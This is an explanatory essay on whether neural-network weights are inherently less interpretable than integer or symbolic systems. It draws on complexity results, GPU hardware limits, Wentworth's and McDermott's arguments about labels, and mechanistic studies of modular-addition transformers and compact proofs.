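# Are numeric weights harder to interpret than integers or symbols? Evidence from parallel reasoning systems

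## Weights, integers, symbols and parallel hardware

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. Each weight fixes how strongly one part of the network affects another. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes them less wrong. The weights stay the same once training ends. An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes one particular input, and the next input replaces it. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the files that store them contain only decimal numbers.

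Researchers disagree about whether numeric weights are what make neural networks hard to interpret. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and some people conclude that engineers should build AI out of something else. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 forum post by the pseudonymous 1a3orn, attributes the difficulty to the complexity of what the networks learn.

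People who want an alternative to numeric weights usually hope that integers or explicit symbols would stay readable and still run on the fast parallel processors that made neural networks practical. A single neuron is enough to illustrate the issue.

### One neuron, written several ways

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a fire alarm has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: smoke, heat, and a test mode that an engineer switches on during maintenance. The neuron computes

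total = 0.9 × smoke + 0.7 × heat − 1.3 × test − 0.5

and the alarm sounds if the total is zero or more. Smoke alone gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it sounds. Smoke and heat together during a test give 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it stays silent. There are only eight possible inputs, and anyone who works through the other six will find that the neuron computes this rule: sound the alarm if there is smoke or heat, and test mode is off. The formula and the sentence are the same function in two notations.

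*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls such a neuron a perceptron and defines a deep network as stacked layers of neurons. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of activations, h, and computes f(hW + b). W is a matrix, a rectangular table of the weights of every neuron in the layer, b is the list of biases, and f is a simple function applied to each result. Usually f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

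Computers normally store weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. This format cannot represent 0.9 exactly, so the computer stores the nearest available value. It also rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Integers avoid this rounding as long as they stay within range. The alarm works just as well with integer weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −1.

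Some networks go further and allow only weights of −1, 0 and 1. One neuron cannot compute the alarm rule under that restriction. Smoke or heat alone must set off the alarm, so both weights must be 1. A test-mode weight of −1 can cancel only one of them, so smoke and heat together during a test would give the same total as smoke alone. Three neurons can compute the rule. One detects smoke without a test, another detects heat without a test, and the third fires if either of those does. Each neuron is simpler, but there are more of them, and the same trade-off appears in real systems.

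In the written rule, "smoke" is a symbol, a discrete token that rules combine by its identity and not by its size. Lowering the smoke weight from 0.9 to 0.8 changes none of the eight answers, while at 0.4 smoke alone no longer triggers the alarm. The symbol can't be adjusted by degrees in this way, because it either matches a condition or doesn't. This is the classical sense of "symbol", used in early AI programs that applied production rules and logical inferences to symbolic expressions. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay that recounts this history, treats symbols as graded and partly subjective, but the strict sense makes the comparison with weights clearer. "Smoke" is also easy to read partly because it is an English word, an advantage that a rule about x17 would lack.

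### What "numeric" runs together

People who criticize a network for being numeric tend to have four properties in mind at once. Its values are continuous, so they can change by tiny amounts, whereas discrete values jump from one option to another. Its content is distributed, so a single fact may be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other facts (superposition is an extreme form of this), whereas local storage keeps each fact in its own place. Its content is learned rather than written by a person. The network is also very large.

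None of these implies the others. The alarm neuron has continuous weights, but it is tiny, a person wrote it, and each weight concerns exactly one input. Credit scoring gives an example with learned continuous weights. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-score company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

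A decision tree, by contrast, is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests with an answer at the end of each path, and all of its content is discrete and local. Practitioners often train hundreds of trees and combine their outputs, because the combination predicts better. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies how hard it then becomes to explain a decision, even though each tree is still as readable as before. One way to explain a decision is to find a set of input values that guarantees the answer and includes none that could be dropped. For any fixed number of trees, a program can find such a set in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. But that power rises with the number of trees, and the paper's hardness results suggest that no cleverer method will avoid this.

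The systems in the following sections vary the four properties separately. Some keep floating-point weights but differ in the size of the network or how it distributes its content. Others keep the network but restrict its weights to integers or replace them with logical clauses. One is entirely discrete and symbolic and takes up 200 terabytes.

### Three tests of inspectability

The word "interpretable" has no settled meaning. Lipton complained of this in 2016, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined while sorting models by categories taken partly from Lipton. A narrower term, inspectability, is more useful. It means how far a person or a program can read a part of a system, trace one of its answers, or prove one of its properties.

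Reading a part means saying what a single weight, unit, clause or rule stands for. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every part can be read this way. The alarm neuron qualifies, since its weight of 0.9 is how strongly smoke counts towards sounding the alarm. Even so, a weight that looks clear can mislead, because its meaning depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

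Tracing an answer means following the steps that led from one input to one output. This is a weaker requirement than Lipton's simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. He notes that a decision tree's answers can be easy to trace even when the whole tree is too large to simulate. A tree with twenty tests on every path has more than a million endings, but reaching any one of them takes only twenty steps. A program can always trace a deep network's answer by logging every multiplication, but nobody can follow a log of several billion multiplications, so it is of little use unless someone finds a shorter description of the same steps. Lipton also argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

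Proving a property means showing that a statement holds for every input in a stated range. For example, we can prove that the alarm never sounds in test mode by calculating the largest total the neuron can reach with test mode on. That total is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is below zero, so the alarm does not sound in any of the four cases.

An alarm neuron with sixty sensors instead of three still passes two of these tests. Each weight stands for one sensor, and tracing an answer takes about sixty additions. The third test, checking whether fewer than one in a hundred of the possible sensor readings set off the alarm, is harder. There are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and although some choices of weights make counting fast, no known method is fast for every choice. Barceló and colleagues determined how hard this question and two others are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs.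 In the results below, "easy" means a program can answer in polynomial time.

| Question about a model | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip this answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do some k of the inputs guarantee this answer? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

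A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin; the results are for diagrams that never test the same input twice on one path. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P are thought to be harder still. The deep network does worst or ties for worst in every row, which fits the common opinion of deep networks. Neither the neuron nor the diagram is easier to interpret in every row. A program can find the inputs that guarantee a neuron's answer by ranking them by how much each contributes and taking from the top, but this shortcut doesn't work for a diagram. Counting the inputs that produce a yes is easier for a diagram, because a program can add up the yes answers along its branches, while for a neuron it must work out how many combinations of weights clear the threshold.

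Whole numbers make that last problem easier. If the sixty weights are small integers, they can produce only a modest number of different totals, and a program can count how many combinations lead to each. This method does not work for deep networks, because neurons with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can build any logical formula, as the three-neuron alarm suggests. These results concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of what people find understandable.

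Researchers can also prove properties of a network that nobody can interpret. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and one version of it consists of 45 neural networks with 300 ReLU units each. A ReLU is either on (the input passes through) or off (the output is zero), so a checker that tried every combination would face up to 2³⁰⁰ cases for each network. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that first ignores the on-or-off conditions and works only on the remaining linear equations. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), researchers used it to verify various properties of these networks without having to interpret any individual unit. The solver handles linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, for example that no small change to a given input will change the answer. It uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding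 errors could affect the proof.

### What a GPU does well

The hope is that readable alternatives would also run fast on parallel hardware. In practice that mostly means GPUs, chips first developed for computer graphics that now train and run most neural networks. A GPU splits a job into threads, often millions, that each do a small piece of the work. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the chipmaker's programming guide, explains that the GPU handles threads in groups of 32 called warps, and that all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time.

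A warp slows down when its threads need to do different things. If only half of them meet an "if" condition, the chip switches off the other half while those threads carry on. *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 6*, teaching material from Louisiana State University, gives an example in which odd-numbered threads add 10 to a number and even-numbered ones subtract 10. The warp runs both instructions in turn, with half its threads idle each time. In the worst case, where every thread takes a different path, the program runs 32 times slower.

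Memory works similarly. The chip fetches data in blocks of 32 bytes, and a typical number takes up 4 bytes. When the 32 threads of a warp read 32 neighbouring numbers, the chip fetches exactly the 128 bytes they need. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* contrasts this with threads that read from scattered places, where each thread needs its own block. The chip then fetches 1,024 bytes to deliver 128, wasting seven eighths of the traffic.

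Matrix multiplication suits this machine almost perfectly because every thread multiplies and adds, whatever the values are, and the weights sit next to one another in memory. Rules generally suit it less well, but the alarm rule would cause no difficulty because a program can evaluate it for 32 buildings at once with the same few AND, OR and NOT operations for each. If a system has thousands of rules and the result of one decides which comes next, its threads soon reach different rules, and each has to look up facts in a different part of memory.

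Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured the gap on a machine with an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU for workstations. Some of their figures for a matrix multiplication and a logic routine were:

| | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Compute throughput | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Use of the arithmetic units | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Warp execution efficiency | 96.3% | 54.0% |
| Reads served by the fastest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |
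| Use of main-memory bandwidth | 39.8% | 70.3% |

The logic routine leaves most of the arithmetic units idle while it keeps main memory busy. Complete programs show the same effect. In AlphaGeometry, a Google system that proves geometry theorems by combining a language model with a symbolic engine, the symbolic part did 19.3% of the arithmetic but took 63.8% of the running time. Wan and colleagues had a reason to look for such a gap, since they were proposing a processor to close it. They report that their design runs this kind of reasoning 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and edge GPUs. If that is correct, much of the slowness comes from running rules on a chip suited to matrices.

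## A causal network with its labels removed

Running rules on a GPU sacrifices speed, which makes sense only if rules are easier to understand than weights. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that they are not. He removes the labels from a small model that almost everyone finds readable.

The model is a causal network, a kind of diagram associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second. The season influences both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Wentworth gives no numbers, so those in the table are illustrative and assume a year with only spring and summer.

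| With labels | With random strings |
|---|---|
| Spring: 50% of days | q7f = 0: 50% of days |
| Rain: 40% in spring, 10% in summer | m9x: 40% if q7f = 0, 10% if q7f = 1 |
| Sprinkler: 10% in spring, 50% in summer | zk2: 10% if q7f = 0, 50% if q7f = 1 |
| Wet: always with rain or sprinkler, otherwise never | b4t: always with m9x or zk2, otherwise never |
| Slippery: 80% if wet, otherwise never | w1d: 80% if b4t, otherwise never |

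On an average day the chance of rain is 25%. The sidewalk is slippery on 40.4% of days, and 20% of days are both rainy and slippery, so if we learn that the sidewalk is slippery, the chance of rain rises to 20/40.4, or about 50%. If we then notice that the sprinkler is on, the chance drops to 15%, partly because the sprinkler accounts for the water and partly because a running sprinkler makes summer more likely. If instead a neighbour switches the sprinkler on by hand regardless of the season, the chance of rain is 25%, since the neighbour's action is no evidence about the season. These results agree with common sense, which is why the network looks so easy to interpret.

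The right-hand column gives the same answers. The probability of m9x is about 50% given w1d, and 15% given both w1d and zk2. Wentworth points out that the same code could just as well model his sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, those two affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting his productivity the next day.

Even someone who had the right-hand column and a list of the five original names could not match the names to the variables with certainty. q7f = 0 could mean spring, with m9x as rain and zk2 as the sprinkler, or summer, with m9x as the sprinkler and zk2 as rain. Both versions have more rain in spring and more sprinkling in summer. To choose between them, somebody would have to check whether it is raining or the sprinkler is running on a day when m9x is on.

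### What the argument needs

Wentworth starts from the fact that the names of a causal network's nodes have no effect on the mathematics. He takes interpretability to be the job of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. For a neural network, a success might be finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. For a causal network, the job is to work out what a node tracks without relying on its name. He concludes that a node named "tree" needs the same checking as a neuron suspected of detecting trees, and that we are no better at checking one than the other.

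The mathematical premise holds. The "wet" node could be written as a neuron with a weight of 1 for rain, a weight of 1 for the sprinkler and a bias of −1. Changing the notation doesn't change the node, so it would be odd if one version needed less checking than the other.

Wentworth's definition of interpretability is easier to dispute. He anticipates the objection that causal models were never meant to connect labels to real objects, and he accepts it, but replies that interpretability is about exactly that connection. This definition covers only one of the three tests of inspectability, reading a part. Tracing an answer and proving a property don't require names. Anyone can follow the calculation in the right-hand column and prove from it that w1d never occurs without m9x or zk2.

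But to get from a proof that "w1d never occurs without m9x or zk2" to a fact about sidewalks, we need to know what the strings stand for. If we label them wrongly, we can end up believing something false even though the proof is valid.

### McDermott's renaming test

Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens". Lisp was a standard programming language of early AI, and the complaint about such names goes back to AI researcher Drew McDermott's 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Ireson-Paine's later summary, which has the same title, describes three bad habits that McDermott ridiculed and admitted to having himself. One is the "wishful mnemonic", naming part of a program after what the programmer would like it to do. McDermott spent three pages on misuses of "is a".

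*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's best-known example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent" and may mislead many people, most of all himself. He advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

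He recommended the same test for semantic networks, which store facts as links between named nodes. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* retells the case of a program that contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott renamed the second node and got IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked much more dubious. Yudkowsky goes further and renames everything, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). That might be about hamburgers or apples, and the English names "don't grow back" once deleted. So the alternative to inscrutable matrices that Yudkowsky has in mind can't just be a program with English words in it.

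Removed labels can sometimes be recovered. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that stores Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen as an isolated fact, which it could not regenerate if it were deleted. But if someone scrambles all the numerals in a complete addition table, we can still identify zero, because adding it leaves every number unchanged. One is the only other number that is not a sum of two non-zero numbers, two is one plus one, and so on up the table. The relations between the symbols fix what each symbol means. The sidewalk network has too few relations to do this, and its symbols are also supposed to refer to things outside the model.

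People give numeric systems wishful names too. Mitchell's examples include the words "neural" and "learning", and IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She makes the same point about tests with names such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the measured human scores on several of these tests, and journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But programs could succeed on many of the tests by using statistical shortcuts. Someone who names a neuron the tree detector because it responds to a hundred photographs of trees risks the same kind of mistake.

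Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead of its rivals, because its neurons come without names that could make us think we understand them better than we do. That advantage disappears when researchers name neurons without checking that the names are accurate.

### Earned labels and decorative ones

McDermott's "until proven innocent" implies that a name can be justified. This is easiest when the name belongs to a measured input. If the "rain" node takes its value from a rain gauge, the name records where the number comes from, and deleting the name loses that information even though the arithmetic stays the same. A definition that people can check also justifies a name. Lipton gives the example of a decision-tree node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Anyone who can measure blood pressure can check whether a patient belongs there.

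Neural networks have labels of this kind on their inputs. In an image network, for example, each input is the brightness of a particular pixel. Lipton thinks these labels are sometimes better than those of linear models, which just add up weighted inputs. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, whereas linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. In one case from his own research, linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent neural network (a type built for sequences) only by using inputs that a person could not readily explain.

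A node's label can become wrong when nothing measures the node directly. Suppose no sensor records whether the sidewalk is wet, and training sets the numbers for the "wet" node to predict slips as accurately as possible. People also slip on icy mornings when there has been no rain and the sprinkler is off, so training may make "wet" likely on cold days to improve the predictions. The node then tracks something like "wet or icy", and its label is wrong. Someone would have to compare the node's value with the actual sidewalk on many days, including unusual ones, to find this error, because the diagram doesn't show it. They would have to do the same for a neuron.

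Wentworth's argument is strongest here, and it depends on the node being learned. When a person defines every node and measures every variable, most of the labels are justified before the model runs. People who find causal networks readable are usually thinking of models like that.

Even a correct label doesn't show what the model has learned about the thing it names. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The label was correct, because the patients did have asthma, but they died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given these patients less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. The label was still useful, because a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk has a reason to be suspicious, and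 would have no such reason if the variable were called x17.

### Five parameters or a trillion

A reply posted under Wentworth's essay accepts his main point but calls the title too strong. Suppose a causal or probabilistic model needs M unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a deep network needs N. M may well be much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the commenter thinks the deep network is obviously less interpretable. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, that claim may still be literally true, but it is misleading because nobody can understand either model.

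A person who examined one parameter per second would get through 5 in five seconds, 5,000 in under an hour and a half, and a trillion in almost 32,000 years. Lipton notes that people can disagree about how long is reasonable for working through a model, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. If two models are both far beyond that range, a person can't work through either in a reasonable time, even if one is a thousand times smaller.

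The sidewalk network needs 11 numbers, including one for each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. Its arrows keep the count down, since a table of all the combinations of its five yes-or-no variables would need 31. But causal networks can still be large, because a node with twenty yes-or-no influences can need more than a million numbers, one for each combination. The commenter expects that a probabilistic model capable of general intelligence would contain billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data.

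M may not be much smaller than N on hard problems. Another commenter expects flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep learning. On this view, a much smaller model is enough only when people already understand the process well, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that there is little more to extract. If so, the 5-against-5,000 case mostly arises where the problem was simple or people had already solved much of it. This fits 1a3orn's view that the difficulty comes from what the networks have to learn.

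Size also explains Lipton's point that a long rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. Suppose a clinic refers a patient who has at least 8 of 15 symptoms. One neuron can compute this with fifteen weights of 1 and a bias of −8. Writing the same policy as a list of rules, each naming a set of symptoms that is enough for a referral, would take 6,435 rules. Each rule would be clear, but a reader might go through hundreds without realising that the policy is just to count. A rule language that allowed "at least 8 of these" would express it in one line, so transparency depends on how well the notation suits the function. Large hand-written rule bases do have this problem of length in practice.

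### A short program that learns

Writing a short, clean learning algorithm and letting it learn the rest might avoid the problem of size. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) imagines such an algorithm as an elegant program with comments explaining every choice. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He labels the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and its support is uneven.

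His most concrete evidence is deep learning. The algorithms for training and running a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, are not very complicated, but the trained network is. A reply under the essay makes the same point by asking whether the source code of the hoped-for program contains the fact that tyres are usually black. If it does, somebody has to write down every such fact, and the code becomes enormous. If it doesn't, the program has to learn about tyres, and the readable code no longer contains what we want to inspect. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, already had a simple learning algorithm in this sense.

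Wyeth also cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates it. The theorem rules out a tiny program that predicts everything well, but not a large one whose contents are well organised, like those of an encyclopedia.

Wyeth also argues from compression. A file that can't be compressed any further has no regularities left, so it looks random. If understanding something means compressing it, he suggests, then a mind full of deep knowledge would look like noise from the outside. Labels would be among the first things removed, since the calculation doesn't need them. But this applies fully only to a perfectly compressed system, and someone with the program that unpacks a compressed file can still read it.

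His last reason is Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for any algorithm that solves them there is a faster one. According to a commenter, the improvements in a simplified version of the proof come from replacing long computations with stored answers. A system that kept improving this way would accumulate answers with less and less visible reasoning behind them. However, theorists constructed these problems to prove the theorem, and it is unclear how much the problems resemble those an intelligent system would face.

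Wyeth doubts that starting from a short program would make the resulting system safer, and it might not even help people determine what the system is optimizing. A language model's initial training has a clearly defined objective, predicting the next piece of text accurately, but the trained model may have developed different aims. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to produce somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms, mainly because designers could choose more wisely what the system should optimize.

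## A transformer that learned modular addition

1a3orn argues that networks are hard to understand because what they learn is complex. If so, a network that learns something simple should be readable even though it consists of floating-point weights, and researchers can check whether it is.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that networks are hard to interpret because of what they have to represent. Image networks build up from detectors for lines and curves to detectors for eyes and faces. A language model has to represent far more, because people write about everything that exists and many things that don't. 1a3orn predicts that any model that matched GPT-4, a large OpenAI model from 2023, at predicting human text would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever engineers built it from. The known alternatives to matrices might be even harder to interpret. Brain-like artificial neurons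 fire at their own times instead of in step, and in some analog hardware, even reading the strength of a connection could take a lot of work.

The post compares people who complain about inscrutable matrices to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations and decides to try something else. Kepler used those tables to find his laws of planetary motion. One commenter thought the comparison was weak because engineers can choose how to build an AI, while astronomers can't choose how the planets move.

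Nobody has built a rival to GPT-4 out of readable parts, so the prediction about language remains untested. Small networks trained on simple tasks are easier to study, and 1a3orn counts some of them among the successes of interpretability research. The classic example is a transformer that learned modular addition.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Addition modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6, and 3 + 6 = 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

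Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out how the networks did it. The main network had one layer, 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights. It took in two numbers and an equals sign and scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counted as its answer. The input represented each number with an arbitrary code, so nothing in it indicated that 5 comes after 4.

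There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

The network learned to represent each number as a position on a circle. With seven numbers, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. In the formulas below, w is this step.

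First, the network looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which are the coordinates of its position on the circle. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with coordinates −0.90 and 0.43, and 6 is at 308.6°, with coordinates 0.62 and −0.78.

Next, it combines the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

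For 3 and 6 these give −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of 2. Nine steps around a circle of seven points end at the same point as two steps, so the network never has to subtract 7.

Finally, it compares this position with the position of each possible answer c. The score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
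| Score for 3 + 6 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer scores 1 because the two positions coincide, and the scores fall away on both sides.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, leaving very little margin. The network uses five circles at once, which widens the margin. Adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn on the others. A wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

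### What the weights showed

None of this is visible in a printout of the weights. The researchers found it with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They applied it to the weights that turn each input number into a set of coordinates. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores could be approximated with ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of their size.

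Most of the neurons also specialized in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with only one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Frequency 14 had 44 neurons, and their output weights contained almost nothing but that frequency. Someone with the right notation can therefore say what most of the neurons do, which is the first test of inspectability.

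A pattern in the weights might not affect the answers, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's calculation (ablation) and measured the change in the loss, the error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

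Nanda and colleagues made similar measurements at earlier stages of training. The network memorised examples for about 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped when the memorised answers faded. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. This favoured the circular method because that method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok.

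Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" for one circuit in a tiny network. They think larger models would need automated methods, and the measures they used to track training apply only to small networks on this one task.

### The same sums by another method

Two networks can both represent numbers on circles but add them by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much each position draws on the others, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value. Both networks put the numbers on circles. The first used the method described above, which the researchers call the Clock, and the second used a method that nobody had described before, the Pizza.

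The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which ordinary attention makes possible. With fixed attention, the network instead averages the two positions to get their midpoint. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. To get the sum, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which a layer of ReLU neurons can do.

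This method works less well when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. In the modulo-7 example, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both equal 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6.

This difference helped Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%, because each circle works well on sums where the others are weak. They also found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly between the two methods, and that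 some networks learned more complicated methods.

The Clock and the Pizza differ in detail, but they can count as the same algorithm when described more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, for example, a group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart. This narrows the answer to roughly fifteen candidates, and groups with other spacings narrow it further.

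The original explanation also had a gap, although Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the explanation described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They worked this out for Pizza networks.

Each neuron in a group receives the same wave, shifted by a different amount. The ReLU cuts off the negative half, and the neuron's output weights follow another wave with almost exactly twice the shift. Adding up the outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Apart from the weakening for nearly opposite numbers, the exact area is (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network has to compute. In the main network studied, the rectangles' total was within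 3% to 5% of the exact area on average.

Although the same network's neurons carried out the Pizza method, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in its final scores and the Pizza formula for only 86%. Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which strengthened the score in exactly the cases where the Pizza method is weak.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies simpler networks and proves that idealised versions of them, made from cosine waves or square waves, almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons grows without limit. The proof does not guarantee that any particular trained network is accurate, because a trained network has a limited number of neurons and its waves are less clean.

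### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running Nanda's network on all 12,769 pairs proves how accurate it is. This soon becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows, but an explanation of the network might allow a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which has almost 17 million possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, which gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs on average.

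These transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so most of the attention goes to the largest number, which they copy to their output. A proof can take advantage of this simple mechanism. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects the answer, so the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers and can cover the rest with a general argument.

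| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check each path through the network separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the shorter proofs can't establish that accuracy because the explanation isn't exact. Every part of the network contains small leftover numbers with no known pattern. The shorter proofs have to allow for these numbers combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues call these compounding errors a key obstacle.

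They tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to test any explanation of how a network works. It is hard to get a short proof with a useful guarantee from a vague or wrong explanation.

Yip and colleagues used the same approach for their rectangles. Without running every pair, they could prove only an upper bound on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. This shows that the explanation captures something real about one layer, but it doesn't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

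### Addition in a production model

Language models learn to add as a small part of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Haiku was the lightweight commercial model of their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably in part because of superposition, so the researchers trained a substitute for them with 30 million units, called features, that respond to more specific things. They then traced how the features influenced one another on a particular prompt.

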